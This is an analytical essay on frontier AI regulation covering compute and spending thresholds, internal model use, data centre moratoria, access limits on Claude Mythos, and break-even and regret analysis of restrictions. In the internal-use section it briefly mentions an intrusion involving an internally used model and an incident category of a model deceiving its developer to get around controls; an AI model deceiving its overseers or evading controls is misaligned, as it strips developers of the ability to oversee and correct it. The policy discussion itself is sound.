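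The FRONTIER Act also counts money spent on security and evaluation towards its spending thresholds. A developer that has spent $950 million on building models would cross the $1 billion threshold by adding $60 million of security work. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends leaving out work that only reduces risks to society, provided the developer can justify the exemption to an auditor. The flaw would be easy to fix and is minor because the sums are small compared with a frontier budget and some security work also protects the company's own profits.

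How these texts combine their tests matters more. To count as large under the FRONTIER Act, a developer must pass the compute test, the revenue test and the spending test. Each added condition excludes some harmless companies but gives risky ones another way to avoid being covered. Casper and colleagues recommend instead that crossing either a cost threshold or a compute threshold be enough, because a developer can substitute one for the other. For example, it can spend more money on data written by people, which uses no computing power, or use a lot of computing power to generate data cheaply.

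### Whether the laws reach internal use

The three American texts cover models that a company never releases, because their definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has trained, or started to train, a large enough model. California and New York require large developers to manage catastrophic risk from internal use and to send the state regular summaries of their assessments. The FRONTIER Act does the same and adds outside verification for the upper tier. Its emergency orders could also suspend internal use, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

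The internal-use duties in California and New York still leave a gap because they apply only to large developers, and both states define size by revenue. A laboratory with $5 billion in funding and no customers would be exempt, even though it uses its models only internally. Investors' money doesn't count as revenue, and a parent company's revenue counts only if the parent controls the laboratory.

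The second gap is that in California and New York, losing control of a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. The July intrusion into Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would have been reportable only under another category, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The FRONTIER Act drops this condition.

It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers models that a company uses only internally. The Act applies to companies "placing on the market" general-purpose models, and one of its recitals (the explanatory notes that courts use to interpret a law) excludes models used solely for research, development and prototyping before they are placed on the market. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) sets out the argument that internal deployment therefore falls outside the Act, and the reply that "placing on the market" could be read more broadly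 to include some of it.

The exclusion is awkward because, on a plain reading, it covers automated AI research: a model that does nothing except improve other models is used solely for research and development. A regulator could answer that the recital protects research on an unfinished model, not research done by a finished one. No company can be sure which reading would win. This uncertainty matters in practice. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) notes that, according to OpenAI's technical report on the July intrusion, a model used only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role.

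### Why fixed compute thresholds age

A training threshold is based on the assumption that more training makes a model more dangerous. This was reasonable when nearly all of a model's ability came from pre-training, but three developments have weakened the assumption.

A threshold based on training compute can miss abilities that depend on computing at run time. A reasoning model usually does better when it has longer to work on a problem, but this extra computing happens each time someone uses the model, so it isn't counted as training. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. It outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. A developer can also run hundreds of small models together on one task, and a law that counts each model's training separately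 would not cover the group.

Another is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". The student gains much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the computing. Casper and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model, excluding the cost of the teacher. Casper and colleagues would count the teacher's training too, but would exempt free, openly available models because their training records are often missing and anyone can use them anyway. A developer that distils from someone else's open-weight model could therefore stay below the threshold without breaking the rules.

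The third is the falling cost of capability. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. This is the cost of running models, so the decline makes run-time reasoning a bigger problem. A year later, the same money buys about 13 times as much model use at a given level of performance.

The compute needed for training may not fall at the same rate, but suppose it does, and suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations to train on the day a law passes. With a 13-fold fall each year, it would take 7.7 × 10²⁴ operations after one year, already below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, and 5.9 × 10²³ after two, less than a hundredth of the American threshold. Even if the compute needed fell only 3-fold a year, it would drop below the EU's threshold in a little over two years.

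As budgets grow, a fixed threshold also covers more models that are no longer remarkable, because more companies train models above it. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold, which dates from 2023, within months. A threshold can therefore be too low to single out frontier models and too high to catch a small, dangerous one, and changing the number can't fix both problems.

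### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, propose to get around this by having the law cover companies. Their sample text applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The law would then deal with a company's risky activities as a whole.

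Part of their case is that it gets harder every year to decide what counts toward a compute threshold. Examples include a failed training run, the computing used to produce artificial training data, and the later learning of a model that never stops training. States could decide differently, so that a model is covered in one state but not in another. California's law, which came a few months after the paper, counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but this settles only some of the questions.

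They also argue that some dangers don't come from any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Two models that are safe on their own may also be dangerous when combined, for instance if one is a capable agent and the other contains some knowledge of biological weapons. A rule about the properties of individual models would not cover any of these cases.

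Regulators could approve frontier AI models one by one or supervise the companies that develop them. A drug stays much the same after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve each drug separately. A bank's products can suddenly become dangerous if the bank is badly run, so regulators supervise the bank. Frontier AI looks more like banking in this respect, because developers keep changing their models and how they use them. Regulators who supervise the company also don't have to decide when an altered model becomes a new one. A developer could report regularly on any major new capability, whichever model it appeared in.

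A developer might evade the measure by splitting its research among several subsidiaries, each spending $900 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with this, for example by treating companies under common control as one, and that so few companies are at the frontier that such splitting would be easy to spot. This seems right for corporate structure, but it is less convincing for accounting inside a large technology company, where the same engineers and chips may serve both AI research and ordinary products.

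A more serious objection is that rules based on company size will miss dangerous models built by smaller developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this. They think that if weapons-related capabilities spread widely, company-based rules would still be necessary but no longer enough. They admit they have no very good answer for the risks those rules would miss, though they recommend investing heavily in defences.

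How much this objection matters depends on whether the danger lies at the frontier or at a fixed level of capability. The risk from automated AI research is mostly at the frontier, since the companies with the most chips and the best models can accelerate fastest. A spending threshold continues to cover those companies as the frontier advances. Help with building a weapon becomes dangerous at a fixed level of capability, which gets cheaper to reach every year, so a spending threshold will miss more of this danger over time. The company-based approach therefore works well for automated research but poorly for widely available models.

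Spending thresholds also go out of date, though more slowly. OpenAI's computing commitment for 2026 is about 50 times the paper's sample threshold. A company can now spend $1 billion a year and still be well behind the frontier, so a government that wanted to cover only the leading companies would already need a higher threshold.

### What updating rules can repair

A law can include a procedure for changing its thresholds. The usefulness of this procedure depends on how often officials use it and whether they can raise the thresholds, lower them, or both.

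Casper and colleagues suggest revising thresholds every three to six months. If the cost of a capability falls 13-fold a year, it falls about 3.6-fold in six months and 169-fold in two years. The FRONTIER Act requires a review only every two years, and a change couldn't take effect for at least 180 days after publication.

The bill also lets the responsible official raise the thresholds but never lower them. Raising them reduces one of the two errors by removing harmless companies from the list, but it can't add a dangerous developer that has learned to build more capable models with less compute. The bill requires the official to consider improvements in algorithmic efficiency, but these are often a reason to lower a compute threshold, which only Congress could do under this wording.

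Each year from 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions. It can propose widening or narrowing them, and the legislature decides whether to act. The department must also consider whether a developer can predict its status under the definitions before training and whether outsiders can check that status. New York's regulator may recommend updates in its annual reports from 2028.

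The EU has the strongest legal power to update its rules. The Commission must amend the threshold when technology makes that necessary, and can do so without a new law. It has been slow to use this power, and the official text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10²⁵. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision.

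Frequent updates would keep the threshold current, but training compute would remain a poor guide to models that gain their ability from distillation or run-time reasoning. A threshold low enough to cover a dangerous distilled model would also cover many harmless ones. The EU's power to designate a single model is more useful in those cases, since it can cover a small, dangerous model without changing the rule for everyone else. Similarly, a developer's right to argue that its model poses no systemic risk can exempt a large, harmless one. Both require someone to examine the model, and a unit of 36 people can do that more easily for a handful of exceptions than for every model that an outdated threshold misclassifies.

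## Does the measure slow the use of existing AI?

A measure aimed at frontier research can also slow diffusion, the everyday use of existing AI, by raising its price, limiting its supply or delaying its release. A clinic that wants a model to draft letters, for example, may have to pay more or wait. Most of the people who lose out pose no danger, so a good measure keeps their losses small. Existing AI here includes finished models that companies hold back, since people could be using them.

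### Diffusion and proliferation

Proliferation, the spread of dangerous capabilities to more actors, is easy to confuse with diffusion because the same model can contribute to both. Suppose a new model is very good at finding flaws in software, and a rule lets only 200 approved organisations use it. The rule limits proliferation because criminals can't easily get the model, but it also slows diffusion because a small hospital that isn't approved can't use the model to find flaws in its own systems. Approving any hospital that proves its identity would recover some of the lost benefit at little extra risk.

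Adoption of existing AI is still far from complete. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), although the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect from AI on operating profit, no more than before.

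Most businesses could buy access to a capable model today, so something other than supply must be holding many of them back. A short delay to the newest model would probably make little difference to a firm that hasn't tried the existing ones. A large rise in the price of AI would matter more, because it would give hesitant firms another reason to wait.

### Where the measure acts

A measure's effect on diffusion depends largely on which layer of the industry it restricts.

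| Layer | Example of a measure | Likely effect on the use of existing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | A ban on new data centres | Large, because customers and researchers use the same chips |
| Research | A cap on computing power for research | Small, or positive if the spare chips go to customers |
| Training | A cap on the size of training runs | Small at first, but better models arrive later |
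| Release | A 30-day hold before launch | Each new model arrives late, while older ones stay on sale |
| Use | A tax on everything a model writes | Direct, because every user pays more |

An invented example shows how much the layer matters. A country's AI companies have 100 units of computing power, half for research and training and half for serving customers. They plan to add 100 more over the next year.

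| | Research and training | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 50 | 50 |
| Next year, no measure | 100 | 100 |
| Next year, building ban, same split | 50 | 50 |
| Next year, building ban, companies favour research | 80 | 20 |
| Next year, research capped at 50 | 50 | 150 |

If companies favour research under a building ban, research gets 60% more computing power and customers get 60% less, which is the opposite of what a frontier measure should do. Companies that need revenue might favour customers instead, but the ban doesn't require this. The cap holds research at today's level and triples the computing power for customers. The tripling is optimistic, because companies might build less if they couldn't use the new chips for research. A government could also combine a building ban with a requirement to reserve computing power for customers.

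The Institute for Progress wants pacing to work like the cap in this example, and suggests moving some of the freed chips and staff to specialised tools such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. It criticises a data centre ban because the ban would slow AI research and also stop people using new computing power for other problems. Calero makes a similar argument in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, adding that a ban would slow the spread of weaker AI, and that this spread lets institutions practise before stronger systems arrive.

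A building ban would not completely stop the spread of existing AI. Running a model at a given level of performance keeps getting cheaper, so the same chips can serve more people over time. But some of the saving presumably comes from newer chips, and a ban would prevent many of those from being installed.

### Restrictions on data centres

Data centres are the buildings whose chips train and run AI models. On 3 November 2026, US voters sided against them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across 10 states (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Ohio held 21 of the votes. According to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026), voters either banned construction or halted all planned facilities in their municipalities. In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a data centre of up to 1.4 gigawatts, residents recalled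 the mayor and two commissioners who had backed it.

The reasons were mostly local. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, reported that voters were concerned about energy bills, land use and local control. Mahoney adds air pollution and water use. In Texas, another grievance was the state's sales tax exemption for data centres, which is projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion, according to Ruddock (2026) in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*. But worries about AI itself may have played a part. In an NBC News exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, sees hostility to data centres largely as an outlet for wider economic anxiety about AI, though his company needs more data centres.

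New York had already paused certain state environmental permits for data centres able to use 50 megawatts or more, under an order Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 14 July. Foley & Lardner's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026) explains that the pause lasts until officials finish a review of the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and host communities. Hochul expected the review to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline. It exempts applications that were already complete, projects that need only local permits, and centres used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or certain research. By May, data centres with a combined demand of nearly 12 gigawatts were waiting to connect to the state's grid.

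The federal proposal is much broader. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in March, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez sponsors the House version. The bill would halt construction and upgrades of AI data centres until Congress passes laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, protect workers from displacement, share the industry's wealth, and shield consumers and the environment from the effects of data centres. One of those laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. In November, a group of House Democrats urged Congress to pass the bill, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Republican Senator Josh Hawley also called for a moratorium, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?*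 (2026).

It would be unfair to fault a town's ban for failing to control frontier AI, since few residents expected it to. The federal bill can fairly be judged by that standard, because its sponsors offered it as a "reasonable pause to the development of AI to ensure the safety of humanity" (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*).

As a frontier measure, the bill restricts too much. It covers sites used for the "development or operation" of AI models at scale, so it treats a data centre that serves hospitals like one that trains the next frontier model. A second definition covers any site above 20 megawatts with liquid cooling or very high-power server racks, whether or not it is used for AI. That could include a supercomputer for weather forecasting. The ban on upgrades could also stop a company from replacing old chips with more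 efficient ones.

Existing data centres could keep running during the moratorium, and frontier developers could keep using them for research. The moratorium would probably slow that research eventually, because new experiments need ever more chips. But it would start to limit the computing power available to ordinary users at the same time, and the developers would decide whether to cut back on serving users or on their own research first.

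State and local restrictions have even less effect on frontier research, because a developer can build elsewhere. New York had not attracted the biggest data centres before its pause, according to the Associated Press' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026). But moving gets harder as restrictions spread. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of planned US capacity. The federal bill would also make it harder to move abroad, because it would ban exports of chips for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws. The ban would also slow the use of AI in those countries.

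Narrower rules could serve the local aims while slowing the use of existing AI less. Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal have proposed requiring data centres to have their own power source, so that they don't drive up other people's bills. A data centre that met this condition could still serve customers. The requirement would not address frontier risk, so a government would need a separate measure for that.

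### Limits on access to Claude Mythos

Anthropic first restricted Claude Mythos Preview voluntarily. It announced the model in April 2026 but didn't release it to the public because it could find weaknesses in the computer systems of banks, governments and hospitals. Instead, Anthropic gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing. On 2 June, about eight weeks after the announcement, it extended the programme to roughly 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to TechTarget.

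The delay gave these organisations a chance to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. Their work could also help people without access, because everyone who installs a software maker's update benefits from the fix. This would reduce the loss to a small hospital for software it buys from others, but not for systems it built itself. The programme's success depends on how many serious flaws the organisations fixed and how quickly users installed the updates, so the number of organisations taking part is a poor guide to it.

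In June 2026, the US government told Anthropic to stop any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to ensure compliance, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported on 13 June. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that by 1 July the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and Anthropic had restored access. The interruption therefore lasted about two and a half weeks.

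Any American hospital or software company that was using these models to look for flaws lost them too. The order also cut off foreign attackers for those weeks, but it did not distinguish them from foreign defenders. Project Glasswing gave chosen defenders access while most attackers had none, whereas the June order cut off both groups. The order briefly limited proliferation, but it did so by stopping all diffusion of the two models.

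### The 30-day early-access programme

On 2 June, before the shutdown, President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary programme for testing models before release. Free Malaysia Today's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026) reports that Mythos prompted the order and that the original draft allowed for up to 90 days of government access. Under the final terms, described in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, officials are to develop a classified test of hacking ability and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before releasing it to trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. The order rules out using the programme to create a compulsory licence.

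The effect on diffusion depends on whether the 30-day hold adds to the developer's schedule. A company that would have spent the month on its own final tests may lose no time. If the company has to wait, each model arrives a month late. This delay doesn't build up as long as the hold doesn't slow the research behind later models, so after ten releases users are still one month behind. Under a building ban, by contrast, the shortage grows for as long as the ban lasts.

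Users who aren't trusted partners would wait longer than a month, because the 30 days come before the partners' period of early access. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* also points out that if a new release would fix a security flaw in the current model, a 30-day hold leaves many companies with the flaw for another month. An exemption for security fixes would solve this if developers could deliver the fix without the new model's extra capabilities.

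### Evidence from privacy law

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) measured how a privacy law affected the spread of another technology, mobile apps. It examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. The study found that about a third of available apps left the store as a result, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of the market, it estimated that the law would reduce the value consumers got from apps by about a third in the long run.

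The estimate relies heavily on the timing of the fall, because developers anywhere in the world had to comply if they served Europeans, which left no clean comparison group. Other changes in the store around May 2018 could therefore explain part of the fall. The figure for consumers also leaves out the value of better privacy.

*Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion* (Miller and Tucker, 2009) had a better comparison, because US states adopted different medical privacy laws at different times. It found that laws restricting the release of patients' information reduced hospitals' adoption of electronic medical records by more than 24%. Part of the value of electronic records comes from exchanging them with other hospitals, so each hospital that didn't adopt them made adoption less valuable for the rest. The states that passed these laws may still have differed from the others in ways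 the study couldn't fully control for.

Both laws regulated use, which affects diffusion directly. Their results are a reason for caution about broad rules that cover everyone who builds or buys AI products. They are a poor basis for predicting the effects of a rule that covers the internal research of five companies. They also show that a rule can greatly reduce adoption without banning anything.

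### When slower adoption helps

A measure may be meant to slow the use of AI when that use causes harm. Job loss is the main example. Amodei thinks policy can help by "slowing down job loss" while society works out how people will find income and purpose. He favours paying employers to keep staff and insuring workers who have to take lower-paid jobs. These policies would probably slow the replacement of workers without stopping firms from using AI to help their existing staff.

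Calero proposes a tax on running AI models above a set level of capability because, in Calero's view, mass unemployment would come from widespread use of powerful systems. A flat tax on all use would also apply to AI that helps people do their jobs. With the threshold, weaker systems would stay cheap and could keep spreading, while the tax slowed the use of those most likely to replace workers.

Supporters of the data centre moratorium could make a similar case, since the bill's conditions include policies to prevent job displacement. But a chip shortage would restrict AI that helps workers as well as AI that replaces them. Scarce computing power goes to the highest bidders, and a company that expects to save thousands of salaries can outbid a clinic that wants help with its letters.

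## What does the measure cost if the risk proves small?

Experts disagree about whether automated AI research will be dangerous, so a government could restrict it and later find that there was little to fear. The country would then have made four kinds of sacrifice unnecessarily. The government would have spent public money on inspectors, testing and courts. Companies would have spent money and staff time on compliance. People would have missed the benefits of products that arrived late or never. The government might also have lost options, because some decisions are hard to reverse. Winter and Bullock (2026) warn in *Radical Optionality* that changing course after committing to a system of regulation can be difficult and costly.

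Delayed benefits are the easiest cost to overlook because they don't appear in anyone's accounts. Winter and Bullock think that heavy regulation of nuclear power has probably led to hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution that cheap nuclear energy would have prevented. Delayed benefits can also be by far the largest cost. Suppose new AI models would bring the public $400 billion of benefits a year. A measure that delayed all of them by six months would cost $200 billion, far more than inspectors could plausibly cost.

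### What companies pay to comply

Figures for the cost of complying with frontier AI laws are forecasts, and most concern drafts that later changed. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that compliance would cost between 0.07% and 1.34% of the investment needed to build a model, or about €1.4 million for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations and €0.8 million for one trained with 10²⁴. This would cover five extra staff for several months, an outside evaluation and paperwork. The Future Society was arguing for stricter rules at the time, and it priced a demanding draft from the European Parliament instead of the final Act. It also left out the cost of any delay to a model's release.

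According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated that compliance would cost about $600,000 at first and $100,000 a year afterwards. This estimate is for a "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants, so it is of little use for estimating the cost for frontier models.

Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several chatbots to read New York's RAISE Act and estimate the work involved. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. Even at $1,000 an hour, the highest estimate comes to $2.8 million, or about 0.6% of the $500 million in revenue at which most of the final law's duties begin. Rinehart used a version of the bill that required regular outside audits and predated the amendments aligning the law with California's,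 so the estimates are a poor guide to the work companies will face.

California's official estimates for SB 53 cover the state's own costs. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) reported that the state's Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that on eight staff and outside consultants. The California Senate Rules Committee (2025) repeated these figures in September, although lawmakers had by then made a different agency responsible for receiving incident reports. The bill's sponsors said that its requirements for companies were minimal compared with what developers already did voluntarily.

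The Biden administration proposed a federal reporting rule that never took effect. According to Rinehart's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), the Commerce Department estimated that it would take 5,000 hours a year across up to 15 companies, or 333 hours each. Industry groups said this was far too low. Winter and Bullock, by contrast, describe the burden as about five companies each sending one email every few months. The legal review behind each email may be slow, which could explain some of the gap.

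Official estimates like this one have a poor record. Rinehart cites a 2018 Government Accountability Office review of 200 such estimates, which found that one was as much as $270 million too low and another was more than 12 million hours too high. But none of the figures for frontier laws suggests that disclosure costs a large developer more than a few million dollars a year. If the true cost were ten times higher, it would still be small compared with OpenAI's $50 billion computing budget, although it could matter to a smaller competitor.

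### The break-even rule

Whether a cost is worth paying depends on what it might prevent. Let C be the cost of a measure, L the loss if the danger is real, and r the share of that loss that the measure would remove. If the probability of the loss is p, the measure saves p × r × L on average. It is worth its cost if this saving is greater than C, which means that

p > C / (r × L).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. Someone who thinks the danger is more likely than this should support the measure, and someone who thinks it less likely should oppose it.

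| Measure | Cost (C) | Possible loss (L) | Share removed (r) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agency | $84 million | $500 billion | 0.5% | 3.4% |
| Broad restriction | $200 billion | $500 billion | 30% | 133%, so it never pays |
| Broad restriction, larger loss | $200 billion | $5 trillion | 30% | 13% |

The Institute for Progress puts the cost of a fully funded CAISI at $84 million a year, and the other numbers here are invented. If a disaster would cause a $500 billion loss, the agency would prevent 0.5% of it, or $2.5 billion, so it would be worth funding if the probability of disaster were above 3.4%. The restriction would prevent $150 billion of the same loss but cost $200 billion, so it would lose money even if disaster were certain. If the possible loss were $5 trillion, the restriction would prevent $1.5 trillion and be worth its cost at any probability of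 disaster above 13%.

The last two rows describe the same restriction, but a larger guess about the size of the disaster turns it from a measure that could never cover its cost into one that many people would support. The share removed matters just as much. If the agency would prevent only 0.01% of a $500 billion loss, it would save at most $50 million and never cover its cost, so a cheap measure isn't automatically a good one. Nobody has measured r for a testing agency or L for a runaway AI system, so an evaluator should try a range of values and say which ones would reverse the answer.

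Very large values of L cause a further problem. Some scholars argue that even a tiny chance of human extinction outweighs any ordinary benefit, because the loss is in effect infinite. The break-even probability falls towards zero as L grows, so almost any restriction would be justified. Winter and Bullock reply that powerful AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so delaying it could make C unlimited too. If both C and L are unlimited, the formula has no defined result.

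### Minimising the worst regret

When nobody can put a credible number on p, a government could instead try to avoid the decision it might regret most. "Regret" here means how much worse an option turns out than the best choice would have been. With a possible loss of $5 trillion, the three options compare as follows:

| Option | Regret if the danger is real | Regret if it isn't | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
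| Do nothing | $1,300 billion | none | $1,300 billion |
| Fund the agency | $1,275 billion | $84 million | $1,275 billion |
| Restrict research | none | $200 billion | $200 billion |

If the danger is real, the restriction prevents $1,500 billion of losses at a cost of $200 billion, so a government that did nothing would be $1,300 billion worse off. The restriction has the smallest worst-case regret, so it is the best option by this method, however unlikely the danger is.

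Expected value can favour a different option. If the danger has a 5% probability, the restriction saves $75 billion on average and costs $200 billion, while the agency saves $1.25 billion on average and costs $84 million. Someone who trusts the 5% figure should fund the agency and not restrict research.

The regret method doesn't require p, but it does require L and r. With a possible loss of $500 billion, the largest regret is $200 billion for the restriction, $2.4 billion for doing nothing and $84 million for the agency, so the agency is the best option by this method.

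In a choice between one measure and doing nothing, minimising the worst regret gives the same answer as expected value with a 50% probability that the danger is real. The government's regret is C if it acts and the danger isn't real, and r × L − C if it does nothing and the danger is real. The method therefore favours acting when C is less than half of r × L, which is the break-even rule with p at one half. Fifty percent is a high probability to assume out of ignorance. The method is useful for showing how bad a mistake could be, but it is a weak reason to impose a $200 billion cost on people who may be in no danger.

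### Low-regret measures

A low-regret measure costs little, or brings other benefits, even if the harm never occurs. If those other benefits are worth B, the break-even probability becomes (C − B) / (r × L). Once B is as large as C, the measure is worth having even if the danger has zero probability.

In the Institute for Progress's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say that government might regulate counterproductively and that they aren't certain the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides. They therefore looked for steps that would be useful either way.

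One measure is a larger budget for CAISI, which has about $15 million this year. The White House has requested $27 million for 2027, close to the $26 million that the Institute for Progress considers enough for a limited version of the agency. The larger, $84 million version would have 184 staff at about $350,000 each, including benefits and other overheads, or $64 million in total. Adding 10% for further overhead, and then 18% for contracts and computing, brings the budget to just under $84 million. Even if automated research proved harmless, the agency could check foreign models for hidden backdoors and help other departments decide which AI systems are safe to use.

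Pathogen early warning has a stronger case on these grounds. The Institute for Progress wants the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to spend $80 million a year on sequencing the genetic material in samples from travellers, wastewater and clinics to spot new diseases early. The system would work on natural outbreaks as well as on any pathogen made with AI's help. If it prevented $80 million of ordinary disease damage a year, it would pay for itself even if AI posed no risk.

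Better cyber defence would also be useful however frontier AI develops, because hackers already attack the software it would protect. One proposed project would use AI to find and patch flaws in open-source software over three years. Another would translate hundreds of millions of lines of old code into Rust, a programming language that rules out some common kinds of flaw. The institute expects the translation to save billions of dollars, but it gives no total cost for cyber defence, so nobody can work out a break-even probability.

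Some of the 23 recommendations fit the "low-regret" label less well. Tighter controls on chip exports would cost American companies sales and slow the use of AI in the countries that lose access. The institute values the controls for extending the US lead over China, so whether they are low-regret depends on what that lead is worth if AI research turns out to be safe.

### What it is worth to keep an option open

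Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and to spend generously on being able to regulate well later. They argue that even if there is a 95% chance that the money is wasted, a 5% chance of some benefit would justify the cost a thousand times over. That is an exaggeration, though their conclusion can hold without it. An $84 million agency would break even if it had a 5% chance of preventing $1.68 billion of losses. To justify its cost a thousand times over, it would need the same chance of preventing $1.68 trillion, a third of the losses from a $5 trillion disaster, which is a lot to expect from an agency that only tests models.

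If the possible loss is $5 trillion and its probability is 5%, restricting research now would cost $125 billion more than it saved on average. If the government could first find out whether the danger was real and still act in time, it would impose the restriction only if it was needed. The net gain in that case would be $1.3 trillion, and because the chance of it is 5%, being able to wait is worth $65 billion on average.

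The agency's $84 million is about 0.13% of $65 billion, so the agency would be worth funding even if it raised the government's chance of making this choice correctly by only 0.13 percentage points. Much of the value of testing and reporting comes from improving later decisions, and an estimate of r that counts only the harm testers prevent directly leaves out that value.

This requires the government to build the agency before it needs the answers. Winter and Bullock point out that recruiting experts, arranging secure testing and writing suitable legal powers takes years. If the work starts only when the danger is obvious, it may be too late for a measured response.

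### Rules that wait for a trigger

A government can legislate a rule that takes effect only when a stated condition is met. The Institute for Progress wants CAISI to draw up guidelines that include such "if-then" commitments. Its illustrative triggers include an AI system that finds an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption, and one that helps someone make an effective biological weapon below a set cost.

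Suppose a trigger for the $200 billion restriction would go off in 70% of futures where the danger is real and in 10% of those where it isn't. With a 5% probability of danger and a possible loss of $5 trillion, correct alarms would be worth $45.5 billion on average and false alarms would cost $19 billion, for a net gain of $26.5 billion. Restricting research immediately would instead lose $125 billion on average. The trigger also lowers the break-even probability of danger from 13% to about 2%. If it went off equally often in both kinds of futures, the break-even probability would return to 13%, because the alarm would carry no information.

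A trigger can go out of date just as a fixed compute threshold can. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock note that DeepSeek's cheap training made this threshold more or less obsolete within months.

A trigger can also be too vague to settle an argument. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers' own safety frameworks usually have no explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. A company facing an expensive restriction would dispute any condition that left room for interpretation. With much less at stake, METR and Anthropic have already disagreed over whether Anthropic's models might have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

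The most serious problem may be that the trigger goes off too late. A trigger based on actual damage goes off only after someone has been harmed. Even a trigger based on capability needs a wide margin, because officials take time to respond. The Institute for Progress estimates that AI's hacking abilities double about every five months. If a restriction took ten months to come into force after the trigger went off, those abilities would quadruple in the meantime. Setting the trigger at a quarter of the dangerous level would solve this but cause more false alarms.

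In the invented example, if the restriction arrives so late that it removes 10% of the loss instead of 30%, the break-even probability rises from 2% to about 9%. If it removes less than 4%, it costs more than the damage it prevents, however likely the loss is.

Officials may also ignore the warning. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's new models days before the government forced them offline in June 2026, but its findings seem to have had little influence on the decision, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. If the restriction took effect automatically, officials couldn't ignore the warning, but nobody could stop a false alarm before it cost billions. A reasonable compromise is to let the restriction start automatically and lapse after a few weeks unless officials confirm it.

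### Are low-regret measures too weak?

Critics say low-regret lists favour measures too weak to matter. The cost criterion does push in this direction, because measures that require little of companies are the most certain to cost them little. If each of the Institute for Progress's 23 recommendations removed 0.5% of the possible loss, together they would remove about 11%. With a 50% chance of a $5 trillion loss, and with each recommendation costing as much as the agency, the list would be worth about $270 billion after costs. The restriction would be worth $550 billion, so a government that believed these numbers would be wrong to stop at the list.

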